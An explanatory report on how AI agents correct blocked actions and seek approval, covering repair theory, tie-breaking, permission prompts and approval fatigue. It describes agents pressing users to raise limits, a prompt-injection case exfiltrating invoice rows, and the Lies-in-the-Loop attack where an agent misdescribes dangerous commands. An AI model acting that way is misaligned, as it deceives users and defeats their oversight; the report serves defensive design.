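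How much this saves depends on how the cases are built. Some have chains of six inherited requirements, where a single answer can supply the whole chain. If an ordinary booking is missing only one fact and one approval, the minimal set and the full list are the same.

### Agents that press for exceptions

An agent can make many forbidden actions permissible by persuading someone to relax the constraint. If its training rewards finished tasks, it may learn to request a higher spending limit whenever that is easier than finding a cheaper flight. Small requests can also add up, as when two $20 increases raise a $100 limit by 40 per cent. Comparing each request with the user's original limit would show the total increase.

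The guard built by Wang and colleagues leaves the agent less room to do this. The guard, not the agent, writes the approval request, using the exact call and the current records. Only the reply "CONFIRM" counts as approval, and each approval covers one execution. Only a developer can change the rules.

In one airline task, for example, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation only if it was refundable, and said an earlier representative had approved it. The unguarded agent wrongly believed the booking was recent enough for a refund, and the customer agreed to cancel on that basis. With the guard, the agent explained that the booking didn't qualify and offered to refer the customer to a person, and the reservation stayed in place.

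The guard's request to raise the limit can be accurate and still mislead the user by leaving out an alternative. If the agent proposes the $120 flight without mentioning one for $95, the user may raise the limit unnecessarily. The agent should look for an action within the limit before asking the user to raise it, and tell the user what it found. The user may still prefer to pay more if the $95 flight leaves at four in the morning.

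The way a conflict is described to a model may also affect whether it tries to remove a constraint. According to *From Errors to Proofs*, a model that is told only that no solution was found is likely to abandon the correct answer that the problem is impossible. The paper's system instead lists the conflicting constraints and lets the model either correct one that misstates the problem or leave them all unchanged, in which case the system reports that no solution exists. This works for a written problem because the model can check the constraints against the original text. But a spending limit would not restrict an agent that could correct it in the same way.

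An agent can also serve its user badly by following a constraint too rigidly. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) gave people and language models situations in which the case for departing from a policy gradually grew stronger. People became more willing to make an exception, while off-the-shelf models held rigidly to the policy. An agent like that, given a $100 limit, would turn down a $101 flight without asking, even if the user would gladly have paid the extra dollar.

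A user's past choices can help an agent decide when to ask about changing a constraint. Volkovs, Chiang and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier to predict which type of repair an inconsistency needs, based partly on the repairs the user had chosen before. An agent could use a similar prediction to decide whether to suggest a higher limit or keep looking for a cheaper flight. It would still need the user's approval, because a traveller who has raised the limit for three flights hasn't agreed to raise it for a fourth.

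## What should an agent do when several corrections tie?

Several corrections often tie for smallest under a given measure of change. If nobody would care which one the agent uses, it can pick any of them. Otherwise it needs more information, which may be in its instructions or may have to come from the principal.

### 4,001 ways to pay one invoice

Suppose again that the $10,000 cap is only a limit of the payment software, so the agent may split the caterer's invoice. There are 4,001 ways to split it into two whole-dollar payments, or 400,001 if the payments can include cents, and all of them tie.

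The principal would notice far fewer differences. Suppose the bank holds payments above $9,000 for an extra day and may reject two identical payments as accidental duplicates.

| Larger payment | Number of splits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 1 | The bank may reject the second payment |
| $6,001 to $9,000 | 3,000 | The caterer has all the money today |
| $9,001 to $10,000 | 1,000 | Most of the money arrives tomorrow |

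The 4,001 corrections have only three outcomes, and one is clearly best. Asking the principal to choose among the 3,000 splits that lead to it would waste their time. The agent should use a fixed rule, such as choosing the two closest unequal payments in whole thousands, which gives $7,000 and $5,000. If the agent retries after an error, it will then propose the same payments again, so the bank is more likely to recognise a duplicate.

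Other ties matter more. If a calendar has ten separate double bookings and the agent can fix each by cancelling either meeting, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 repairs, and each disappoints different people. Some violations have infinitely many repairs. *Inconsistency-Tolerant Semantics Based on (Preferred) Repairs* (Bourgaux, 2025) gives the example of a university database in which every student must take a course, but one student's only enrolment is invalid. A repair can enrol the student in any course, including one with an invented name.

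### Acting on what all the corrections share

*Consistent query answering*, the original purpose of repairs, avoids choosing between repairs by accepting only answers that hold in all of them, such as P. Jones's salary in the 1999 example. For an agent, it matters whether every repair contains the same row or whether different rows in different repairs only lead to the same answer.

In another of Bourgaux's examples, a database lists Carol as an associate professor, a full professor and a postdoc, although nobody can be more than one of these. Some of the entries about her teaching also conflict, so the database has 12 repairs.

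| Statement | Repairs in which it holds |
|---|---|
| Carol teaches algorithms | 12, because all of them contain this row |
| Carol belongs to a department | 12, because professors and postdocs all belong to one |
| Carol is a professor | 8 |
| Carol is a postdoc | 4 |

Consistent query answering accepts that Carol teaches algorithms and that she belongs to a department. A stricter method uses only the rows that all repairs contain, so it accepts only that she teaches algorithms. Majority voting would also accept that she is a professor.

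Every split of the caterer's invoice pays the caterer $12,000, so the agent can safely set that sum aside in the budget. But no payment appears in every split, so an agent that made only the payments common to all the splits would pay nothing. This strict method works better for the double bookings, where the agent can confirm every meeting that doesn't clash with another and hold the rest.

Majority voting is a poor way to choose an action. The larger payment is at most $9,000 in 3,001 of the 4,001 splits, or 75 per cent, but that share reflects how many whole-dollar amounts lie in the range, not what the principal probably wants.

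Even an action shared by all the tied corrections can close off an option. Suppose a traveller's new flight breaks a fare limit, and there are two equally small corrections. Both cancel the old ticket, but one then books a 9:00 flight and the other a 14:00 flight. As far as the constraints go, cancelling is compatible with both. But if the agent cancels while the traveller is still deciding, the new flights may sell out, and the traveller can no longer keep the old ticket.

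Before carrying out an action that the tied corrections share, the agent should check that it could still complete any of them afterwards and that the principal could still reject them all. Setting aside money for the fare passes this test because the agent can release it again, but cancelling the ticket does not.

### Ranking what to keep

When the shared part isn't enough, the agent can use stated preferences to rule out some of the tied corrections. *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski, 2018) adds *priorities* between conflicting rows. The notation *x* ≻ *y* means that the user would rather keep *x* than *y*. The priorities may come from dates, the reliability of sources or the values themselves, but they must not form a cycle.

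There are several ways to extend priorities from single rows to whole repairs. Kimelfeld, Livshits and Peterfreund (2016), in *Unambiguous Prioritized Repairing of Databases*, compare them in a table of companies and their chief executives. Each company can have only one chief executive, and each person can run only one company. The table lists Pichai, Page and Brin for Google, and Page and Pichai for Alphabet. The priorities are

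Google–Pichai ≻ Google–Page ≻ Google–Brin, and Alphabet–Page ≻ Alphabet–Pichai.

A repair is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative adds a row that outranks every row it removes. It is *globally optimal* if no alternative removes only rows that are each outranked by some row it adds. It is *completion-optimal* if it is the best repair under some extension of the stated priorities that settles every remaining conflict without creating a cycle.

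| Google | Alphabet | Pareto-optimal? | Globally optimal? | Completion-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | Page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brin | Page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Page | Pichai | Yes | No | No |
| Brin | Pichai | No | No | No |

The repair with Brin at Google and Pichai at Alphabet fails every test, because we can replace Brin's row with Page's, which outranks it.

The repair that places Page at Google and Pichai at Alphabet isn't globally optimal, because swapping their companies adds a better row for each row it removes. The repair is still Pareto-optimal, because neither added row outranks both removed rows.

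The repair with Brin at Google and Page at Alphabet is globally optimal only because nobody directly ranked Pichai above Brin for Google. Any complete set of priorities must include that ranking, because putting Brin above Pichai would create a cycle through Page.

Every completion-optimal repair is also globally optimal, and every globally optimal repair is Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality therefore keeps the most candidates, which makes it the most cautious choice for an agent. If there is only one Pareto-optimal repair, it is also optimal under the other two definitions.

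Writing a priority for every pair of rows would be tedious, so Bourgaux describes a method that derives them from general rules, such as "newer entries outrank older ones" and "full professor outranks associate professor". These rules contradict each other if someone's associate professor entry is newer than their full professor entry. The method then has to resolve the conflict, for instance by giving one rule precedence. An agent could face the same problem if it follows both "later instructions win" and "specific instructions win". For example, a principal might say on Monday to keep Thursday lunch free, then give a later but less specific instruction on Tuesday to accept any time the client suggests.

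Priorities can also apply to missing rows. Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2023), in *Inconsistency Handling in Prioritized Databases with Universal Constraints*, discuss a hospital rule that a patient may receive a certain treatment only after a positive test for a mutation. If the records show the treatment but no test, either the treatment record is wrong or the test result is missing. Their method can rank the absence of one row above the presence of another. An agent's designer could likewise rank the absence of an approval above the presence of a payment, so that the repair would drop an unapproved payment and never invent an approval.

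### Checking whether one repair is left

Staworko and colleagues proved that a priority for every conflict leaves exactly one preferred repair. Partial priorities sometimes do as well. Kimelfeld and colleagues found a fast test for whether exactly one completion-optimal repair is left:

1. Keep every row that no other remaining row outranks.
2. Discard each row that conflicts with kept rows if all the kept rows in that conflict outrank it, either directly or through a chain of priorities.
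3. Repeat until no rows remain to be sorted.
4. If the kept rows are consistent with each other, they are the only completion-optimal repair. If they conflict, there are several.

In the example, no row outranks Google–Pichai or Alphabet–Page, so the test keeps both. It discards the other three rows, including Google–Brin, which Google–Pichai outranks through Google–Page. The two kept rows don't conflict, so only one repair is left. Without the priority between the two Alphabet rows, the test would also keep Alphabet–Pichai. That row conflicts with the other two, so more than one repair would be left.

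This test takes polynomial time for any rules that only forbid combinations of rows. Checking whether there is only one Pareto-optimal repair can be much harder. When the rules are functional dependencies, Kimelfeld and colleagues proved that this check takes polynomial time if the rules for each table are equivalent to a single dependency, and is coNP-complete otherwise. In the coNP-complete cases, a second Pareto-optimal repair is easy to verify once found, but no known method always finds one quickly. Global optimality can be harder still. But if the priorities are *transitive*, so that *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z* always imply *x* ≻ *z* when *x* and *z* conflict, the first test also works for global optimality.

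Most agents' plans are small enough to check every repair, so the greater risk is that an agent invents priorities to break the tie. It would then always find a unique repair, but the choice would be no better justified than a random one.

### Naming the permitted fix in advance

The person who writes a rule can also state how to correct violations of it. An *active integrity constraint* combines a rule with a list of permitted fixes. In *Active Integrity Constraints and Operational Aspects of the Problem of Database Repair*, Cruz-Filipe, Engrácia and colleagues give an example about employees on extended leave, who receive no salary:

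employee(*X*), onLeave(*X*), ¬salary(*X*, 0) ⊃ +salary(*X*, 0).

The left side of the rule describes a violation, in which an employee is on leave but does not have a salary of 0. The right side gives the permitted fix, which is to add a salary of 0. Another rule allows each person only one salary and permits deleting an extra one.

Suppose John is on leave with a salary of 500. An ordinary repair could end his leave or delete him from the list of employees, but the active constraints permit neither. The only repair left is to replace his salary of 500 with 0. If the constraints also permitted ending his leave, there would be two possible repairs.

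Cruz-Filipe and colleagues use *founded* repairs. For each change in a founded repair, some rule must permit that change, and making only the other changes must violate that rule. The repair must also be minimal.

Naming one fix per rule doesn't always prevent ties. If V. Smith has salaries of 5,000 and 8,000, the rule about extra salaries permits deleting either. The rule's author would also have to specify which one to delete, such as the older entry. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that many repairs usually remain even under such restrictions, and that researchers typically assume a person will choose the best one.

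Bienvenu and Bourgaux showed how to translate priorities into active constraints, which specify the permitted fixes, so that the founded repairs are exactly the Pareto-optimal repairs. A designer can therefore start with either priorities or permitted fixes, whichever is easier to write.

For tool calls, a named fix is most useful when the same correction is right every time, as with refunds that must go back to the original payment method. It works less well when customers would want different corrections, as with flight changes that a travel certificate can't pay for.

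### Replacing a value with the only candidate

A conversation can also point to a single correction. Dai and Huang (2026), in *TwinCheck*, built a system that changes an agent's proposed call only when earlier messages or tool results support a specific fix. One of its conditions looks for an outdated value. It applies if

- exactly one argument that identifies the call's target matches a value from before the user's latest message; and
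- the latest message contains exactly one different value of the same type.

The system then replaces the old value with the new one and leaves the other arguments unchanged. In Dai and Huang's example, an earlier lookup returned a card ending in 4332, but the customer now asks to use one ending in 8107. If the agent still proposes the old card, TwinCheck substitutes the new one. If the message mentioned two other cards, the condition would not hold.

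Under another condition, the system deletes a call that reverses an earlier successful step without a request from the user. If the agent repeats a call that has just failed, a language model may suggest an alternative. A replacement runs only if a language model compares it with the original call twice, with the order swapped, and prefers the replacement both times.

Dai and Huang tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks from BFCL, a benchmark for calling tools in multi-turn conversations. On 159 tasks, TwinCheck raised the success rate from 45.3 to 58.5 per cent, fixing 21 failed tasks without breaking any that had succeeded. Because these results were good, Dai and Huang ran more tasks, bringing the total to 320.

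| Replacement | Times used | Tasks rescued | Tasks spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a call that reverses an earlier step | 70 | 37 | 0 |
| Replace an outdated value with the only candidate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Use an alternative suggested by a language model | 0 | – | – |

All 70 deletions removed the same call, which released a car's brake pedal. In one task, the user asks the agent to start the engine and check the fuel. The agent presses the brake, starts the engine and then tries to release the brake, but the pedal is still pressed in the benchmark's expected result. The gain therefore comes from correcting one repeated action by one model in one simulated car.

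The condition about outdated values led to only one replacement in 3,665 recorded decisions, and the task failed anyway. Requiring a single candidate is a sensible precaution, but these results are almost no evidence of how well it works. The language model's comparison made no difference, since it approved all 71 replacements.

An exploratory test used a wider range of corrections on 361 tasks that Dai and Huang had already used during development. Applying all 195 proposed corrections rescued 16 tasks but spoiled 10. The best selection method accepted 83 corrections, which rescued 9 tasks and spoiled none. However, selection can also discard good corrections. In another test with 76 candidates, applying them all rescued 35 tasks and spoiled 2, but a language model that judged them without misleading labels accepted only 3 and rejected all 35 that would have helped.

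### When a question is worth its cost

If shared actions, priorities and named fixes don't break the tie, and the remaining corrections differ in ways the principal cares about, the agent can guess or ask. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that software assistants make such decisions by comparing the expected values of acting, asking and doing nothing.

Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that the principal wants correction *j*, let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the loss if the agent chooses *i* when the principal wanted *j*, and let *c* be the cost of asking. If the principal's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

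minᵢ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ · *L*(*i*, *j*) > *c*.

The left side is the expected loss from the best guess.

Suppose the agent has divided the caterer's invoice into payments of $5,000 and $7,000, but doesn't know whether to send the $7,000 today or after the event. Both plans change the same number of rows. The agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the principal wants to pay everything today. If so, delaying the $7,000 would add a $50 late fee. If the principal instead wants to wait in case something goes wrong at the event, paying early would cost an average of $400 in lost bargaining power. Answering a question from the agent would take $5 worth of the principal's time.

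| What the agent does | Cost if the principal wants to pay today (70%) | Cost if the principal wants to wait (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays both amounts today | $0 | $400 | $120 |
| Delays the $7,000 | $50 | $0 | $35 |
| Asks | $5 | $5 | $5 |

If the agent has to guess, it should delay the $7,000, even though the principal probably wants to pay today, because wrongly delaying costs less than wrongly paying. Asking is better than either guess, and the agent should ask whenever the probability that the principal wants to pay today is between 10 and 98.75 per cent. Below 10 per cent, delaying has an expected cost of less than $5, and above 98.75 per cent, so does paying today.

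The cost of asking includes the cost of any delay. If the principal is on a long flight and waiting for an answer would incur the $50 late fee in either case, asking costs $55, so the agent should pay $5,000 today and delay the rest without asking. Careless answers also add to the cost. If the principal gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.05 × (0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $400) = $7.75, which brings the total cost of asking to $12.75, still less than $35.

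For the 3,000 equivalent splits, a wrong guess costs nothing, so no question is worth asking, however little time it takes.

### Models that ask when they could act

An agent may not have reliable probabilities. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, test language models on a rule that needs only a list of possibilities. Let *A*(*w*) be the set of acceptable actions if possibility *w* is true. The rule looks at the intersection

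*A*(*w*₁) ∩ *A*(*w*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*w*ₙ).

If any action is acceptable under every possibility, the agent should take one, even if there are several. If each possibility has an acceptable action but they share none, the agent should ask. If the constraints rule out every action, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to them. This rule is stricter than Horvitz's approach because it requires a question in the second case even when a wrong guess would do little harm.

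One example has four residents choosing an apartment. They want the one whose worst ranking by any resident is as good as possible.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Apartment 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Apartment 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Apartment 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Apartment 1 wins whether Resident 1 prefers it or Apartment 3, so an agent that doesn't know this preference needn't ask. But if the agent doesn't know whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2, it has to ask, because which of those two wins depends on the answer.

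The benchmark has 2,160 pairs of tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups of people. Both tasks in a pair involve the same kind of difficulty, such as a missing preference, but only one requires asking a question or changing the constraints. A model that asks about every missing preference would therefore get only half of those tasks right.

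| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it should simply have acted. It was right on 99 per cent of the tasks that required a question or a change, but only 86 per cent of those that required neither. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar weakness, making 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should simply have acted.

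The wording of the instructions also affected the decisions. Li and colleagues gave three of the models 2,160 of the tasks with three versions of the instructions. The original version left parts of the answer format vague, the second listed every required field, and the third also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possibility. An answer counted as fully correct only if it also contained a valid action, question or change.

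| Model | Measure | Original | All fields listed | Fields and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Correct decision | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fully correct | 50.8% | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct decision | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fully correct | 32.2% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct decision | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fully correct | 50.8% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

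The large rise in fully correct answers is partly due to format, because the original instructions didn't clearly request everything the scoring program checked. The smaller rise in correct decisions is more interesting. A model that has to write down the best action under each possibility is more likely to notice that the same action works in all of them. But the gains were uneven. When the instructions listed every field, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on tasks about constraints fell from 91.4 to 89.7 per cent, and it reached 93.3 per cent only with the request for evidence.

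The benchmark provides little evidence about ties between changes to the constraints. In one apartment task, no apartment meets both the rent and commuting-time limits, and raising either limit would solve the problem. The scoring program accepts either change, so it doesn't test whether a model would ask the residents which they prefer.

In a separate test of 480 tasks, each task listed the acceptable actions for each possibility, so the model only had to compare the lists. Claude Sonnet 5 made 29 errors, all in a group of 30 tasks where several actions tied because they were acceptable under every possibility. It asked about the user's preferences when it could have chosen any of those actions. GPT-5.6 Terra made no errors. A guard could compare the lists with ordinary code instead of a language model and choose among the shared actions by a fixed rule.

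## How should the choice be shown to the user?

When an agent asks its principal to choose a correction, the principal may never have heard of the rule and hasn't seen the alternatives. The request has to explain both, briefly enough that a busy person will read it.

### A bad request and a good one

Suppose the $10,000 cap comes from the payment software, so the agent may split the caterer's invoice. A bad request would be:

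> Payment blocked by policy PAY-07. The agent has prepared an adjusted plan. Continue?
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

The principal can't tell how much the plan would pay or when. "Always allow" would approve future plans that nobody has described, and "Deny" doesn't mention that the caterer would go unpaid. A better request would be:

> You asked: "Pay the caterer's $12,000 invoice."
>
> The payment did not go through because the payment software accepts at most $10,000 at a time. No money has left your account. You can:
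>
> 1. Pay $7,000 and $5,000 today. This settles the invoice.
> 2. Pay $5,000 today and $7,000 after the event. You would owe $7,000 until then, plus a $50 late fee.
> 3. Pay nothing for now. You would still owe $12,000, plus the late fee.
>
> Any payment would go to the account printed on the invoice.

This version shows the original action, the rule it broke, and what each correction leaves undone. Doing nothing is one of the options and has its own consequences. If the cap were instead a limit on the agent's spending authority, the first two options would have to be removed, and the request should go to a manager who can approve the full amount.

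*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the contents of a permission request matter. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An attacker's hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless it shows where the file's contents came from.

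They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and 12 requests to approve or deny, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
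| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's restriction, stated what the action and the steps before it would do together, and linked that statement to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 per cent credible interval that includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

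### Offering options that differ

A list of the smallest corrections can be useless for choosing between them, since the user would see no difference between thousands of the ways to split the caterer's invoice.

Research on *counterfactual explanations* has the same difficulty. These explanations tell people what would have changed a computer's decision, for instance how much more a rejected loan applicant would have had to earn. Several explanations are more useful if they suggest different remedies, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. In 2020, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan proposed choosing a set of explanations that are close to the person's real situation but far from each other. They measured variety by the determinant of a matrix with entries

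*K*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *d*(*i*, *j*)),

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between options *i* and *j*. For two options, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)². It is 0 if the options are identical, 0.75 if they are at distance 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. In a longer list, one pair of identical options is enough to make it 0.

To use this for corrections, an agent needs a distance measure that reflects what the principal cares about. A split of $9,000 and $3,000 is far from one of $7,000 and $5,000 if distance is measured in dollars per payment, although both settle the invoice today. If the measure is how much the caterer receives and when, the distance between them is 0, so only one would appear on the menu. The three options in the good request differ by this second measure.

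### Questions that a tool can answer

In the good request, the agent doesn't ask which account to pay, because it can read that on the invoice. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) made this a general rule in *POLICYGUIDE*. Their system, PolicyGuide, has a second language model follow each customer request through a flowchart of the company's policy and tell the agent what to do next. Its instructions are to ask the user "ONLY for things no tool can supply".

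If a customer wants to return "the blue lamp", for example, the agent should search the customer's orders instead of asking for an order number. If the customer asks for the cheapest flight, the agent should compare all the flights and choose the cheapest instead of presenting a list. The agent can take the customer's word for preferences and consent, but it must get the facts that decide eligibility from the company's records.

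Kang and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT 5.4 and counted the tasks that succeeded every time.

| Customer-service tasks | Without PolicyGuide | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The retail difference could be due to chance. These results are for the whole system, and Kang and colleagues didn't test the rule about questions separately. The large gain in telecoms probably came more from the flowchart, which keeps the agent on track through long troubleshooting procedures.

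Two other results relate more directly to the rule. In successful airline tasks, the share of changes that the agent made without a required lookup fell from 25.4 to 15.6 per cent. Simulated customers who made false claims to get something forbidden succeeded in 8.7 per cent of attempts, down from 20.0 per cent. But conversations took more than five times as long with the second model checking them, so a user who answers fewer questions may still wait longer.

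### Asking once, in advance

Some choices come up so often that they are worth settling before the agent starts work. Keller's *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time* proposed this for databases in 1986. A *view* shows part of a database, such as the employees in one office. When someone edits a view, the system has to change the underlying tables, and there may be several ways to do so.

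Suppose one view lists a company's New York employees and another lists the members of its baseball team. Removing a name from the first probably means deleting that employee's record. Removing a name from the second probably means changing the entry that puts them on the team, since people can leave the team without leaving the company. The two views have the same structure, so the system can't tell by itself which change the user wants.

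Keller's solution is to question the database administrator when the view is created. For example, the administrator is asked whether users may delete rows from the view and, if so, whether the system should delete the underlying record or change a value in it. If it should change a value, the administrator specifies which one and what to change it to. Each question depends on the earlier answers. After that, the system translates edits without asking what they mean, although it may still ask users to confirm side effects.

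The answers can include conditions. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are two ways of translating edits and *p* is a condition on the database and the edit, then

if *p* then *T*₁ else *T*₂

is also a valid translation, and so is "if *p* then *T*₁ else reject the edit". A principal could give an agent similar instructions, such as "If the payment software's limit blocks an invoice from a regular supplier, split it into as few payments as possible. Otherwise ask me." This would settle the caterer's case without a question. The risk is that a general answer covers a case the principal didn't foresee, such as an invoice that is in dispute.

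A system can also wait until a question first arises and turn the user's answer into a rule. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which offers permissions of different scope. If an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches of the current file or of the whole folder. ConLeash describes each call by what it reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what effects it has. A later call runs without a question if it stays within the permission in all four respects. A search of the user's home directory would exceed either permission, so ConLeash would ask again.

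In a study, 16 participants chose lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones in a conventional system. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people will grant narrow permissions if the menu includes them.

### Asking the most useful question first

An agent with many blocked actions has to decide which questions are worth asking the principal. *Guided Data Repair* (Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem for databases with many suspected errors. Its system groups similar corrections, estimates how much the user's answers about each group are likely to improve the data (the *value of information*), and asks about the most valuable groups first. It also learns from the answers and makes some of the remaining corrections itself. The paper reports a significant improvement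 in quality on real data and examines how much user effort a given improvement required.

Grouping can make a question worth asking. Suppose 24 blocked invoices from one supplier lack a project code. The agent's best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong code costs $10 per invoice to fix. An answer about a single invoice saves an expected $1, less than the $5 it costs to interrupt the principal. One question about all 24 saves an expected $24. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that paying the caterer's $7,000 today would cost the principal $400, the agent should ask about that payment first, because the answer prevents an expected loss of $40.

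Letting the agent learn from the answers is riskier for payments than for data, because a payment based on a wrong prediction may be hard to recover.

### Approving one exact action

The principal's choice has little value if the agent can then do something else. An agent could describe the $7,000 and $5,000 payments accurately, get approval, and send the second payment to a different account. It could also misdescribe the plan. Security researchers at Checkmarx described an attack of this kind, Lies-in-the-Loop, in 2025. A compromised coding agent shows the user a harmless summary of a dangerous command or pushes the dangerous part out of view.

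Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines a property called *consent integrity*, which requires four things:

1. A trusted program, not the agent, describes the action to the user, based on the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact relevant to security.
3. The agent can't alter the display or answer the request itself.
4. The approval covers only the action described.

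To meet the fourth requirement, Weng's prototype uses a *hash*, a short code calculated from the complete action. Changing any part of the action almost certainly changes the code. If *A* is the approved action, *A*′ the one about to run, and *h* the hash function, then *A*′ may run only if

*h*(*A*′) = *h*(*A*).

The prototype rejected all three actions that Weng swapped in after approval, which shows that the check works as designed. But the check protects the user only if the agent cannot bypass it, and the prototype relies on this but doesn't enforce it.

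For the caterer, the hash should cover the whole plan, including both amounts, the account and the dates. If the principal approved each payment separately, they might approve the first without knowing what the second would be.

The second requirement is harder to meet for a coding agent, whose commands can be obscure. Weng's prototype lets some actions that use tools on a trusted list run without asking the user. It raised an alarm for 90 per cent of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, but it also prompted the user for 95.9 per cent of 28,798 normal commands. A longer trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. The requirement is easier to meet for payments and bookings, because a few named arguments describe them almost completely.

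Many products ask users to approve something broader than an exact action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, lists ChatGPT Actions among the systems that ask for approval of a tool instead of a specific command. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes that browser agents show confirmations in a part of the browser that web pages can't alter. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes recording the person's decision as part of the workflow and enforcing it when the action becomes final. A separate log might record the approval but not the evidence the person saw.

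### Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its *elicitation* feature lets a tool's server send the user a question through the application they are using. Under the protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) specification, the server responds to a tool call with a request for more information. The application then shows the question, collects the answer, and resends the call with the answer attached.

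In *form mode*, the user can answer with text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. Each list item can have a readable title, so the caterer's three options would fit. Forms can't contain nested data, so a plan with two payments has to appear as text in an option's title or in the accompanying message. In *URL mode*, the server sends the user to a web page. Servers must use this mode for passwords and payment credentials.

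The user can accept, decline or *cancel*, which means closing the form without choosing. A guard should treat cancelling as no answer and keep the action blocked. It should also choose default values carefully, because applications that support them are supposed to fill them in. If "Pay $7,000 and $5,000 today" were the default, the user could send $12,000 with one careless click. Making "Pay nothing for now" the default, or setting no default, avoids this.

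Elicitation delivers the question and the answer, but the guard still has to check that the action matches what the principal approved. The Model Context Protocol's *input_required* guide tells developers to treat answers as untrusted because they come from the user's application. The guard should therefore check that the answer is one of the options it offered, then verify the hash before anything runs.

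### Do people read the requests?

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they do seem to scrutinise some requests.

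Anthropic tested attention more directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. The decline within sessions is still good evidence that each prompt makes the next one less effective.

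According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

Anthropic's remedy is an automatic check that lets safe actions run and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and Weng cites an independent study of an earlier version that found the check missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the user's instructions left the permitted scope unclear. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) illustrates the effect of instructions with an example in which an automatic checker blocks an action only after the user's request states a restriction on ownership.

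Plans may get more scrutiny because they are rarer, or because they describe an outcome instead of a command. Either explanation is a reason to ask the principal once about the caterer's whole plan instead of asking about each payment.

### Acting first and reporting the change

If an agent corrects an action silently, the principal can't object to a bad correction or fix the cause, such as an outdated limit. Asking for approval adds little, though, if people approve most requests without reading them. When a guard only suggests the corrected call, as in *MENTOR*, the agent knows about the change, but the principal may not.

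A middle option is to make the correction, tell the principal, and keep it reversible for a while. The agent could schedule the caterer's two payments for the evening and send a message saying what it changed, why, and how to cancel. If the principal doesn't reply, the payments go ahead.

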